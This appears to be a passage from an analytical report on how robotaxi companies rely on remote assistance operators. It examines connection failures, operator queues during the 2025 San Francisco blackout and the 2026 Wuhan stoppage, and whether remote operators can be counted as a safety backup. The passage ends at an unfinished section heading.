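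Cruise described the connection as "delayed" and did not say it was lost. If it was only delayed, a slow link was enough to hold up the cars, and a fallback that starts only after total loss would not have started.

Several more Cruise cars stalled near the festival, where a police officer drove one away but could not take control of the others, and the street had to close, according to Fortune (2023). Cruise told regulators that it had to retrieve a car in 177 cases, which took an average of 14 minutes to resolve. San Francisco objected that the company hadn't explained when it started the clock, which could be when the car stopped or only when staff decided that someone had to go there. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reports that city records showed unexpected stops lasting from minutes to hours.

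### Which remedies cover which faults

A backup has to keep working through the particular fault that cuts the link. The table compares three common proposals.

| Fault | Second carrier | Satellite link | Car clears the lane by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd overloads the masts | Helps if the other carrier has spare capacity | Helps under open sky | Helps if there is room |
| Power cut disables masts | Helps if the other masts have backup power | Helps under open sky | Helps if the car can handle dark signals |
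| Tunnel or underground car park | Helps if the other carrier has coverage inside | No help | Helps if the car can drive out |
| Company server fails | No help if both use that server | No help if it uses that server | Helps if there is room |
| Car's modem fails | Helps with a separate modem | Helps with separate equipment | Helps if the ADS still works |

Satellite links don't rely on local masts, so they can keep working through some faults that disconnect two mobile carriers at once. But they need a fairly clear view of the sky, which tall buildings block in the dense districts where robotaxis do much of their business. If a disaster disables the masts, many other people may also switch to satellite service and compete for its capacity. Before claiming safety credit for a satellite link, a company would need to show how often the link works on the streets the company serves, including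 when the mobile networks are down.

A satellite or weak mobile connection can be useful without carrying full video. At 0.5 Mbps, which is far too slow for the 8 Mbps camera stream, a 200-kilobyte still picture (1.6 megabits) takes just over three seconds to send. Text and a location need even less data. An operator could use a still to suggest a way round some cones, though relying on one to judge a flashing school-bus light would be risky. At a minimum, the company would know where the car was, which Cruise's staff did not during the May 2022 outage.

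Another option is a private network. After the North Beach stoppage, Cruise was considering one for its San Francisco cars, according to a city supervisor quoted by the San Francisco Chronicle. A company with its own masts would not have to share capacity with a festival crowd, but the masts would still need power and a connection to the company's servers. Zoox told Markey that its cars use a "private, isolated wireless network" as a security measure. Such a network can run over a public carrier's masts, so the link might still fail if the carrier's network did.

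A car's ability to clear the lane unaided helps with the widest range of faults because it doesn't depend on any connection. It would have been the most useful protection in June 2022, when the server failed. But it works only if the car has somewhere to go and the ADS can choose a route. On narrow streets like those in North Beach, a car may have to drive several blocks to find a space, and it can't back out if a second robotaxi has stopped behind it.

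Cars waiting for an operator's answer need a separate plan for each kind of question. If no reply comes, a car at a dark traffic light could treat the junction as a four-way stop and proceed when the way is clear, while a car facing a school bus should stay where it is. A car blocked by a parked lorry could turn back the way it came. A company could test these plans by cutting the connection during supervised trips, including while cars are waiting for answers, and counting how many leave the traffic lane within two minutes.

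Limiting where and when cars operate can reduce the number that need these backups. A company can use its fleet's connection records to avoid streets with weak signal, or keep cars out of narrow roads when the link is poor. Festivals are easier to plan for than power cuts because their dates are public, and Cruise could have reduced service around Golden Gate Park before the crowds arrived. Such limits mean fewer trips for the company and worse service in some neighbourhoods. Keeping cars away from the park also might not have prevented the problems in North Beach, four miles away, because the company had not expected the festival to affect that area.

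## Checking what happens when many vehicles need help at once

A car with a perfect connection still gets no help if every remote operator is busy with other cars. Robotaxi companies share a small team of operators across a fleet, which works because cars usually need help at different times. But a blackout or a street festival can leave hundreds of cars needing help within the same hour, more than the operators can handle.

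### How thinly the operators are spread

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for about every 43 cars. About half of its agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the 70 include the Event Response Team, senior American staff who deal with collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing. Agents handle only the types of question they are certified for, so if hundreds of cars send the same type at once, perhaps only some of the 70 can answer.

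Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats the ratio of agents to cars as proof that the cars handle most situations alone. It contrasts Waymo with China, where regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. That is a fair conclusion about ordinary days, because 70 people could not keep up with 3,000 cars that each needed help every few minutes. But a company that needs few operators on ordinary days also has few available when something goes wrong across a city.

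Waymo sets its staffing by forecast, and a forecast based on ordinary evenings doesn't account for a blackout. It told Senator Markey that it tracks requests for help by city, time of day and expected mileage, and that software improvements have cut the number of requests per mile. Staffing will change to match, so the reserve of people per car may shrink as the software improves.

The fleet has grown since February. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site summarising an investigation by Fast Company magazine, put it at more than 4,000 cars making about 500,000 paid trips a week. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents. If it still has 70 on duty, there are now about 57 cars per agent.

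Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and told Markey that, if necessary, it will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or move work to another control room. Taking cars out of service works well when demand rises gradually, but it does little for cars already stopped at junctions and waiting for help.

### A queue of 600 cars

Suppose a blackout makes 600 cars ask for confirmation at the same moment, 35 qualified agents are free, and each answer takes 20 seconds. The agents can answer 35 cars every 20 seconds, so they need 18 rounds. The last car gets its answer after six minutes, and the average wait is about three minutes.

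A six-minute delay is bad but short. Real blackouts are worse because the next junction is dark too. Suppose each car requests help again two minutes after it moves off. The agents can give 105 answers a minute, which keeps about 210 cars driving between junctions. The other 390 are standing still at any given moment, and this continues until the power returns or the cars stop requesting help.

The table changes one number at a time.

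| Change | Last answer, if each car asks once | Cars standing at any moment, if questions repeat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 390 |
| 70 free agents | 3 minutes | 180 |
| Each answer takes 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 180 |
| Each answer takes 40 seconds | 12 minutes | 495 |
| Cars ask at half the junctions | 3 minutes | 180 |
| Cars ask at one junction in ten | 40 seconds | 10 |

Doubling the staff, halving the time per answer and halving the number of questions all have the same effect on the queue, but each has a different drawback. Extra staff would have little to do on most days. Ten-second answers would make mistakes like the one at the school bus in Austin more likely. Asking fewer questions requires no extra staff, but each question a company eliminates removes a human check.

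The order in which agents answer also matters. Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are lined up and an agent answers the last one first, that car can't move, and its permission may be out of date by the time it can. If a third of all answers are wasted this way and the cars have to ask again, agents must give 900 answers instead of 600, and the last car waits almost nine minutes. A company could avoid much of this by handling each junction as a group, starting with the car at the front.

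### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios.

Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and their requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike" that left a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution early on, when it ran far fewer cars. It said they had worked during smaller outages, but it had not yet adjusted them to the size of its fleet.

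At first Waymo would not say how many cars had stopped. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a California Public Utilities Commission conference on 9 January, the company's representative, Jack Stoddard, withheld that number and a timeline because he considered them trade secrets. He acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles.

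At a hearing of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors on 2 March, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and said that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Fast Company's investigation, which drew on hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix, gives the same figures but does not independently confirm them. GSMinfo's summary traces both figures to the public hearings, and the count of stops rests on Waymo's own data.

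Other accounts of the hearing describe the numbers differently. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which can't be right if Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city. The figure almost certainly counts stops, and one car could stop several times. The SFCTA also recorded at least 63 manual retrievals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives the same number for cars stopped in intersections, so CBS may have confused those stops with retrievals.

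If workers moved 63 cars and there were about 1,600 stops, around 96% of the stops ended without anyone going to the car. This makes it less likely that most cars were permanently stuck. The count doesn't measure how long they blocked the road, since a two-minute stop and a two-hour stop each count once. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the total includes cars that were only held up by other traffic.

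### Emergency crews and a busy phone line

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. This fits Stoddard's "small number", but the number is a poor measure of harm because one blocked ambulance can lead to a death.

During San Francisco's power outages, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire on Grant Avenue, and he kept sending messages for three hours (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026). GSMinfo describes six Waymo cars blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocking a road at Alamo Square.

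The city's dispatchers also had trouble reaching the company. They called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, while 911 calls were up 40%. The hours of call time suggest long holds, although Futurism's *Beta Tested* says the 31 calls went unanswered. One caller waited nearly an hour, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

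Waymo said a surge in remote assistance requests slowed both its replies to cars and its hotline. Firefighters could use the hotline to report a car that the software and the operators had failed to move. It would have been a more independent backup if it had its own staff, who never handled requests from cars.

People on the street then became the last backup. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police officers had helped clear Waymo cars from at least four intersections by calling the company, calling a tow truck, or moving the cars themselves. She said officers were becoming "default roadside assistance." Waymo replied that first responders had asked for the ability to move its vehicles and that it didn't want them to do so routinely.

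Waymo and Mayor Lurie also give different accounts of why service stopped. Waymo wrote that it paused when officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Lurie said he called the chief executive and asked her to get the cars off the road immediately, and that the company complied. Both may be true, but if Waymo stopped only after the mayor intervened, it had no working rule of its own for when to stop. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

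### Too many requests or lost links

Nobody outside Waymo can yet say how many of the stops came from the backlog and how many from failed connections. Soon after the blackout, several experts told Axios they suspected lost mobile service. CBS News later reported that the 5G network had died, the cars had lost contact with their base, and most had pulled over and parked. It also quoted Waymo's position that the system was simply overwhelmed, but did not establish which was the main cause.

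Waymo's own public explanations mention only the backlog, and some of the evidence supports them. Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park during the evening so that it could return them to depots in waves, which it could not have done if most of them had been out of contact. That instruction could also explain why cars were parked by the kerb, which CBS News attributed to the lost signal, so parked cars are weak evidence of how many links failed.

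The volume of questions alone may not explain why Waymo evidently had a backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had produced a question within three hours, agents would have received about 39 questions a minute on average. The 35 agents in the earlier example could answer 105 a minute, so no backlog would form at that rate unless each answer took longer than about 54 seconds. The questions must therefore have come in bursts, fewer agents must have been available, or the answers must have taken much longer than 20 seconds. Vehicles in other cities also needed some of the agents' time.

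Slow links could have made agents take longer to answer. If a car's video takes 10 seconds to arrive over a crowded network, an agent who needs 20 seconds to answer spends 30 seconds on that car, and the cars next in the queue wait longer even if their own connections are good. In that case, too many requests and bad links would both have contributed to the same stop.

Smith also suggested that the cars may have been able to reach the operators but rejected every suggestion. He wondered, too, whether the software that sorts and assigns requests had worked badly, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He labelled these ideas speculation and wrote most of them before Waymo published its account. The backlog Waymo then described best fits his point about assignment, but it doesn't rule out the others.

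Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, so it could answer the question from its own records. For each of the 1,600 stops, an investigator would need the state of the connection and the times when the request was made, an agent opened it, the agent replied, and the car moved. A long gap before an agent opened the request would point to staffing, and one between the reply and the car's movement would point to the link or to a rejected suggestion.

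### What Waymo changed

The most important change is that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet that a region has lost power. Cars that meet dark traffic signals there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told the supervisors. This corresponds to the row with the shortest queue in the earlier example, and it would work as well for 6,000 cars as for 600.

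The message still has to reach the cars, so it helps most if Waymo sends it before the mobile network deteriorates. It also makes every car in the region less cautious at once. If glare hides a working red light from a car inside a marked region, the car has less reason to wait than before. Waymo has not explained how its cars distinguish a dark signal from one they can't see, which is where the old confirmation check was most useful.

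Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and built a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to disclose its ratio of operators to cars or say when it would increase its capacity to respond. Training hotline staff does not shorten a queue much if there are too few staff. Waymo also pointed to the 1,000 first responders it had trained in San Francisco, but Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that this still left city crews doing the company's roadside work.

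Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Koopman also argued that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. A city can handle 50 robotaxis that all need help, but when the same problem leaves 1,000 needing help at once, operators and tow trucks both run out. Koopman was more worried about an earthquake, which might knock out roads and mobile masts as well as the lights.

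The next large stoppage in San Francisco came on 4 July 2026 and was unrelated to dark signals. As crowds gathered for the fireworks, Waymo cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and blocked key streets, according to a letter from Lurie quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo for the gridlock. Waymo responded that its cars had handled other big events well, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl.

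We can't tell from these statements whether the operators were overloaded that night. But the case shows the limits of removing one question at a time, because an instruction about dark signals doesn't help a car surrounded by pedestrians. Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they can respond to breakdowns in real time before they deploy, and that a federal lawmaker proposed standards on blocking emergency crews later that month.

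A company could run such a test without waiting for a disaster by sending several hundred simulated requests, with realistic video delays, to the operators on duty and measuring how long it takes to handle the last one. The test should include simultaneous calls to the emergency hotline, because both slowed together in December. It should start without warning, since staff who know about a drill will be at their desks.

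### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026) describes a video in which a traffic police officer said at least 100 were affected. Police blamed a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation. They reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

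The passengers had trouble reaching anyone. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a passenger named Lu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road with lorries passing on both sides. His calls through the back-seat screen kept disconnecting. He got through on a hotline, waited almost an hour for the specialist that customer service had promised, and then called the police. Officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m. and escorted him off the road.

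Another passenger, Zhou, waited an hour and a half for a specialist who never came, until passing traffic police rescued her. She said the company charged her the full fare. The doors would open, but some passengers didn't want to step out into fast traffic, so they depended on someone coming to them.

Lu's account in Wang (2026), *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, is slightly different. After about 30 minutes an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and the car left the main carriageway only after its emergency system responded. Help was slow in both reports, but they differ on whether the emergency system ever worked. The system may have failed at first and responded later.

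A hundred cars is far fewer than the 600 in the earlier example, but helping a frightened passenger takes longer than answering a yes-or-no query from a car. If 100 passengers call at once, ten people are answering, and each call takes ten minutes, the last caller waits an hour and a half for an answer. Baidu has not said how many people were answering or why the calls disconnected, so an overloaded phone line and a failure of the phone system itself are both possible.

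Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at once, a break in communication between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. His reasoning is sensible, and the automated message about the network fits it. But a faulty update or a shared map error could also stop many cars together, and Zhu was not part of the investigation.

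### The halt to new licences

In April Chinese authorities stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The halt barred all companies from adding robotaxis, starting new trials or entering more cities, and Baidu's service in Wuhan was also suspended. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out safety reviews. Reuters could not verify the halt (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*), and the ministries did not respond. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

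The authorities resumed issuing licences after finishing the industry-wide review in late June, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026), another Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. By 23 July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed what caused the stoppage.

Apollo Go was taking passengers again in three Wuhan districts by 3 August, about four months after it had stopped. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the original problem as a fault in the company's cloud system, or central servers, but cites no official finding. The only official explanation is still "system failure", which is too vague for other robotaxi companies to check whether their own fleets could stop in the same way.

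## Deciding whether the operator counts as a backup

The Wuhan stoppage fits two opposite views of remote help. Police reported no injuries, as one would expect if a car that loses its remote staff stops and waits. But some passengers had to wait in fast traffic, which was dangerous.

### The industry's argument

Robotaxi companies argue that a missing or mistaken operator costs time and not safety. Their reasoning has four steps:

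1. The ADS does all the driving, even while it waits for an answer.
2. If it can't continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself.
3. The car can wait there safely until someone helps.
4. The ADS checks the help it receives and refuses anything unsafe.

In its 2023 best practice, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) wrote that an automated driving system stops in a minimal risk condition when circumstances exceed its abilities, and that remote assistance can then improve "overall system performance and utilization". AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes the assistants' work as not safety-critical, and as a way to avoid sending someone out to free a stuck car. Yet Darcyne Foldenauer, the consortium's director, told the same publication that AVSC had defined the role of remote assistance in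 safeguarding "performance, efficiency, and safety". The British definition, from BSI, similarly excludes safety-critical interventions from remote assistance but lists safety, along with comfort and continuing the trip, among the things it supports.

The companies seldom say outright that a stopped car can wait safely, but their argument depends on it whenever no operator is available. The argument also assumes that the ADS notices when it is in trouble. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, asks what happens if the vehicle doesn't seek help when it should, can't stay safe while it waits, or receives bad advice.

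The industry is right that the car has to handle sudden dangers alone, and Koopman largely agrees. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), he estimates that a person called into a crisis might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it and act. He concludes that someone who joins only occasionally may not be able to help reliably until the software has stabilised the car. If a company relied on such a person to prevent collisions, its design would be unsafe, whatever it called the job.

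### Waiting in a live lane

A car can be in a minimal risk condition while stopped in a lane of moving traffic. During the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune.

Waymo and Tesla have both built tools for moving cars out of bad stopping places, which neither would need if every stop were safe. Waymo's 2 mph crawl is meant to move a car off a fast road. Tesla told Markey that remote driving lets it promptly move a vehicle "that may be in a compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. The industry has also started to classify stops with a taxonomy of stopped conditions from AVSC (2025), though its stated purpose is to make terms consistent, not to rank the stops by danger.

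How long the car stays there can depend on the operator. According to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025), an ADS can often start driving again from a minimal risk condition on its own but sometimes needs outside support. Suppose a car stops in a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, and one approaching driver in 100,000 fails to notice it. If an operator frees it in 20 seconds, about three vehicles approach in that time, and the chance of a collision is about 3 in 100,000. If the operator is unreachable and a field worker takes half an hour to free it, 300 vehicles approach, and the delay raises the chance to about 3 in 1,000.

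The wait is much less dangerous at the kerb or in a car park, so the companies' argument depends on where their cars stop. A company could support it by publishing the share of unplanned stops that block a traffic lane and how long they last.

### When advice sets a stopped car moving

A mistaken operator can also make a safe stop unsafe. The Waymo car facing the school bus in Austin had stopped correctly and moved only after the operator wrongly answered "No". This disproves the claim that operator mistakes only cause delays, but a single case can't show how often they create danger.

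Clearing a car to proceed is a normal part of a remote assistant's job. In an AVSC example that Foldenauer described to AutoVision News, temporary lane lines at a construction site lead onto the shoulder, where the car may not normally drive. The ADS requests confirmation from an assistant, and the car proceeds once the assistant gives it. The ADS can still check the path for obstacles, but the assistant decides whether the car may use the shoulder.

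Koopman gives more examples in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, including reading a worker's ambiguous hand signals, deciding whether an object is a person or an optical effect, and deciding whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. In his view, what matters is "whether the remote operator's decision can cause harm to road users", not whether there is a steering wheel.

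Koopman suggests counting anyone whose input can cause a crash as a driver. Whether someone's input can cause a crash is a good test of whether their job affects safety, but this definition would include a roadworker who wrongly waves a robotaxi forward, and few people would say that the roadworker was driving it. The company has to count the risk of a wrong answer in its safety case whether it calls the remote operator a driver or an assistant.

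Koopman also cites a Forbes article for the claim that a remote operator gave the wrong command in the red-light case of January 2024, in which a moped rider fell. Koopman writes that the operator called the light green. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) includes what may be another account of the same event, from Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University. She says an operator told a Waymo car to turn left because the light looked yellow on the remote video, when it had already turned red. If both accounts describe one incident, they differ on whether the operator misread the light or saw an old picture, and those faults have different remedies.

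Whether an operator makes a stopped car safer overall depends on the danger of waiting and the danger of a wrong answer. Let *h* be the chance of harm for each minute the car stays put, and *t* the number of minutes that an answer saves. Let *e* be the chance that the answer is wrong, and *r* the chance that moving on a wrong answer hurts someone. The operator reduces risk only if

*h* × *t* > *e* × *r*

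In the lane with 600 vehicles an hour, the risk of waiting, *h*, is 1 in 10,000 per minute, so an answer that saves ten minutes removes a risk of 1 in 1,000. If one answer in 50 is wrong and one wrong release in 100 hurts someone, the answer adds a risk of 1 in 5,000, and the operator removes five times as much risk as they add. Behind a school bus, waiting is nearly harmless. If its risk is one in a million per minute and the answer saves one minute, an operator with the same error rates adds 200 times as much risk as they remove.

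### Redundancy in the companies' letters

Several companies that tell Congress their cars don't need an operator also describe the operator as a safeguard. Tesla wrote that its ADS drives safely "without the need for remote assistance", but in the same letter called remote driving "a redundancy measure in rare cases". It also said its remote staff play a critical part in vehicle safety. Nuro listed the monitoring and auditing of remote assistance among its "multiple independent layers of protection" but didn't explain what makes the layers independent. Motional denied that its remote staff are a failsafe, but wrote in an article on improving remote assistance with AI that some requests get high priority because they have safety implications.

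Waymo's phrase "helpful safety redundancy" fits requests that the ADS sends when it could have proceeded alone, as long as the car waits for the reply. If the ADS would wrongly enter one junction in 1,000, an operator who catches nine of ten such mistakes reduces the rate to one in 10,000. A wrong approval leaves the car no worse off than it would have been with no operator, because the operator can only veto a move that the car would have made anyway.

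In the school-bus exchange, the operator had a different power, to release a car that had already stopped. Both kinds of exchange appear in a log as a question followed by a reply. A company that claims its operators provide redundancy needs to separate the two kinds and report the errors in each.

Even a remote operator with veto power adds no protection if the car doesn't wait for an answer. Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) usually resolves a request before an agent answers, and the company can't count those requests as human checks.

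Waymo's hiring and certification rules fit the view that operators affect safety. The company tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and it immediately decertifies agents who make a mistake until they complete remedial training. These may also be ordinary customer-service quality controls, but colour vision matters mostly for agents whose answers help decide what a signal or sign means.

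### How Koopman and Cummings see the job

In AutoVision News, Koopman once called the consortium's 2023 best practice useful and timely. He said it made clear that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safety, and that frequent calls for help might raise a company's costs but were not a safety problem. He warned only about a car that was "driving confused without realizing it" and never called for help.

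By 2026 Koopman's emphasis had changed. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants*, he strongly disagreed with any notion, apparently based on the AVSC guidance, that assistants have no part in safety, and he called the companies' letters to Markey "really problematic" for implying it. He still wants the ADS's manufacturer held responsible for bad advice that its system accepts, which is close to his 2023 position. The ADS can be responsible for safety and still depend on an assistant's answer, much as a surgeon is responsible for an operation that relies on a laboratory's blood test.

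In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman now proposes replacing "driver" and "assistant" with six roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. He expects people in all six to affect safety. The scheme suits robotaxis because the same remote worker may decide whether a car can pass a bus and later respond to a collision, and evidence that they do one job well is little help in judging the other.

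Cummings reached similar conclusions from studying military drone operators, whom she sat beside in trailers as a doctoral student. Slow links, confusing controls and uneven workloads caused trouble. In one case, a crew trying to launch a missile shut down the engine instead. She thinks robotaxi companies are repeating early military mistakes. Axios calls remote operation "a critical safety system". Her evidence about controls and delay applies more directly to Tesla, which sometimes drives its cars remotely, than to companies whose staff only answer questions. Her point about workload applies to all of them, since their staff can be idle for hours and then overwhelmed.

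She also said drones that lose contact fly to a safe area or land by themselves. A robotaxi that pulls over does something similar, but it has fewer places to stop than a drone has to circle. A company could mark suitable stopping places along its routes in advance, so that a car that loses contact already has a destination.

### Six faults compared

The table assumes a car that uses remote assistance, with no outside cameras and nobody watching it between requests.

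| Fault | The vehicle | The operator | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked camera | Loses part of its view and may stop | Sees the same spoiled picture | Other sensors that cover the same area |
| Confident misclassification | Drives on and sends no request | Has no reason to look | Braking, if the software detects an obstacle of any kind |
| Ambiguous scene | Slows or stops, then asks | Can interpret the picture, rightly or wrongly | The stop itself, and the ADS's check for obstacles |
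| Slow link | Drives normally, or waits longer for an answer | Sees an old picture | The ADS's check, and an expiry time on advice |
| Lost link | Drives on or pulls over, depending on its programming | Sees nothing and can't reply | The ADS, then field staff or police |
| City-wide event | May stop along with hundreds of others | Has a long queue and perhaps a poor connection | Rules stored on board, then police and tow crews, who are also busy |

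An operator adds to what the vehicle can do mainly when the scene is ambiguous. If a camera is blocked, the operator may still notice that the picture is bad, which the ADS might not, and ask for someone to clean the lens. Waymo's agents already check cleanliness remotely, though Waymo did not say whether they check the sensors or only the cabin. Noticing the fault this way takes the car out of service but doesn't restore the view.

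A company could catch some confident mistakes by having people watch the cars continuously, but people struggle to stay attentive. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer*, Cummings described measuring people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving. On average, it fell after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving. Someone watching several cars that rarely make mistakes has even less to hold their attention, so a company would have to prove that its monitors still notice errors late in a shift.

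### The chance of losing both

Suppose a car gets stuck once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and its operators are unreachable 1% of the time. In 100,000 hours, the car gets stuck about 100 times. If the two problems are unrelated, the operators are unreachable for about one of those.

Now suppose that 5% of the stuck events have a cause that also cuts off the operator, such as a power cut that knocks out both traffic lights and mobile masts. The operator is then unreachable in five of the 100 events. In the other 95, the operator is unreachable 1% of the time, which adds 0.95. The total is 5.95, so the car is stuck without an operator about once in 16,800 hours, nearly six times as often as before.

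Halving the time that operators are ordinarily unreachable, to 0.5%, lowers the total only from 5.95 to about 5.5. Halving the share of events with a common cause instead lowers it to about 3.5. A company might do that by enabling its cars to handle dark signals without remote help, as Waymo did after the blackout.

An average also doesn't show when these events happen. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day would drive about 13 million hours a year and get stuck about 13,100 times. Around 125 of those times, no operator would be available by coincidence, and these cases would be scattered over the year. Another 657 times, no operator would be available because of shared causes, and one bad evening could produce most of these cases. A company that measured the shared causes during a year without such an evening might find none and conclude that its two protections were independent.

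### People at the scene

A person standing next to the car can see without its cameras and act without its data link. Two Waymo cases from early 2026 show what a person at the scene can do and what a remote operator can do.

A Waymo car blocked an ambulance during the Austin mass shooting in March. It was picking up a passenger and had stopped sideways partway through a U-turn. Bystanders shouted at the car to move. According to Axios, a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a bystander's video and scanned a code on the side of the car with his phone to contact Waymo. He was in the front seat about 30 seconds later, and took nearly another minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

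Koopman told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation". The officer could see the whole street, including the ambulance, and he could move the car without first getting the ADS to accept a path. But he still had to reach someone at Waymo by phone. If the mobile network had failed, or if Waymo's line had been as busy as it was during the San Francisco blackout, he might have stood beside the locked car for much longer.

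Parking the taxi also took up a police officer's time during a mass shooting. Austin's emergency medical service says it trains its responders to deal with stopped driverless vehicles, and this case suggests that the procedure works when someone answers the call. Responders would be more independent if they could unlock a car and switch off its ADS without calling, perhaps with a physical key or a code held by the city's dispatchers. Companies have a reason to prefer the phone call, because a thief could use the same key.

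The remote operator did more in Santa Monica, calling 911 after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl and later directing the car to the kerb. How much the call helped depends on who else was there. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the crash happened in a school zone at about 8:30 a.m. Parents and school staff could have called an ambulance, but on an empty road at night the remote operator might be the only person who knew about the crash.

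The agent could help because the crash had not damaged the car's sensors or data link. If a harder impact had destroyed the modem, the lost connection could have served as an alarm, provided that the company had staff ready to investigate it.

Moving the car was the riskier of the two actions. The girl had walked to the east kerb, where a northbound car would normally pull over. The agent sent the car to a point north of the crash site, which was sensible if they could see where she was.

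### Which faults earn safety credit

A company can claim safety credit for a remote operator against a particular fault only if, when that fault occurs, the operator can still learn of the problem, see it, and reply in time. The credit is the harm that the operator's right answers prevent minus the harm that wrong answers cause.

An ambiguous scene meets these conditions when the sensors and the data link work and an operator is free. The company can then claim credit in proportion to how often its operators answer correctly, which it must measure separately for each type of question. At a legally required stop, the credit may be negative, as in the school-bus calculation, and the company would do better to let the car wait.

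The company can count the operator as a backup for a blocked camera only if the operator has another view of the same place. It can't do so for a confident misclassification, because the operator gets no request for help. If the mistake leads to a collision that triggers an alert, the company can claim some credit for the emergency call but none for preventing the crash. When the link is slow, it can claim some credit for advice to a stopped car if old answers expire, but it can claim credit for remote driving only up to the speed it has tested at that delay. It can claim none when the link is lost. In a city-wide event, the credit covers only as many cars as the operators can serve in a realistic test with poor connections.

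*Automated road transport systems* (2024), from France's transport directorate (DGITM), applies the same principle: if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, its safety demonstration must cover that intervention. A company can avoid this by claiming no safety credit for its remote operators, but it would then have to show that its cars are safe enough when nobody answers, including cars stopped in live lanes. It would also have to count the harm from wrong answers, because an operator left out of the safety case can still send a car past a school bus.

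Police officers and firefighters are the most independent help available to a stranded car, but a company can claim little credit for them as a backup. It doesn't employ them or decide how many are on duty, and they have more urgent work in a blackout or an earthquake. The company can claim credit for making its cars quick for them to move, if it has timed how long an officer takes to move one when nobody at the company picks up the phone.

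## What rules and audits require of remote operation

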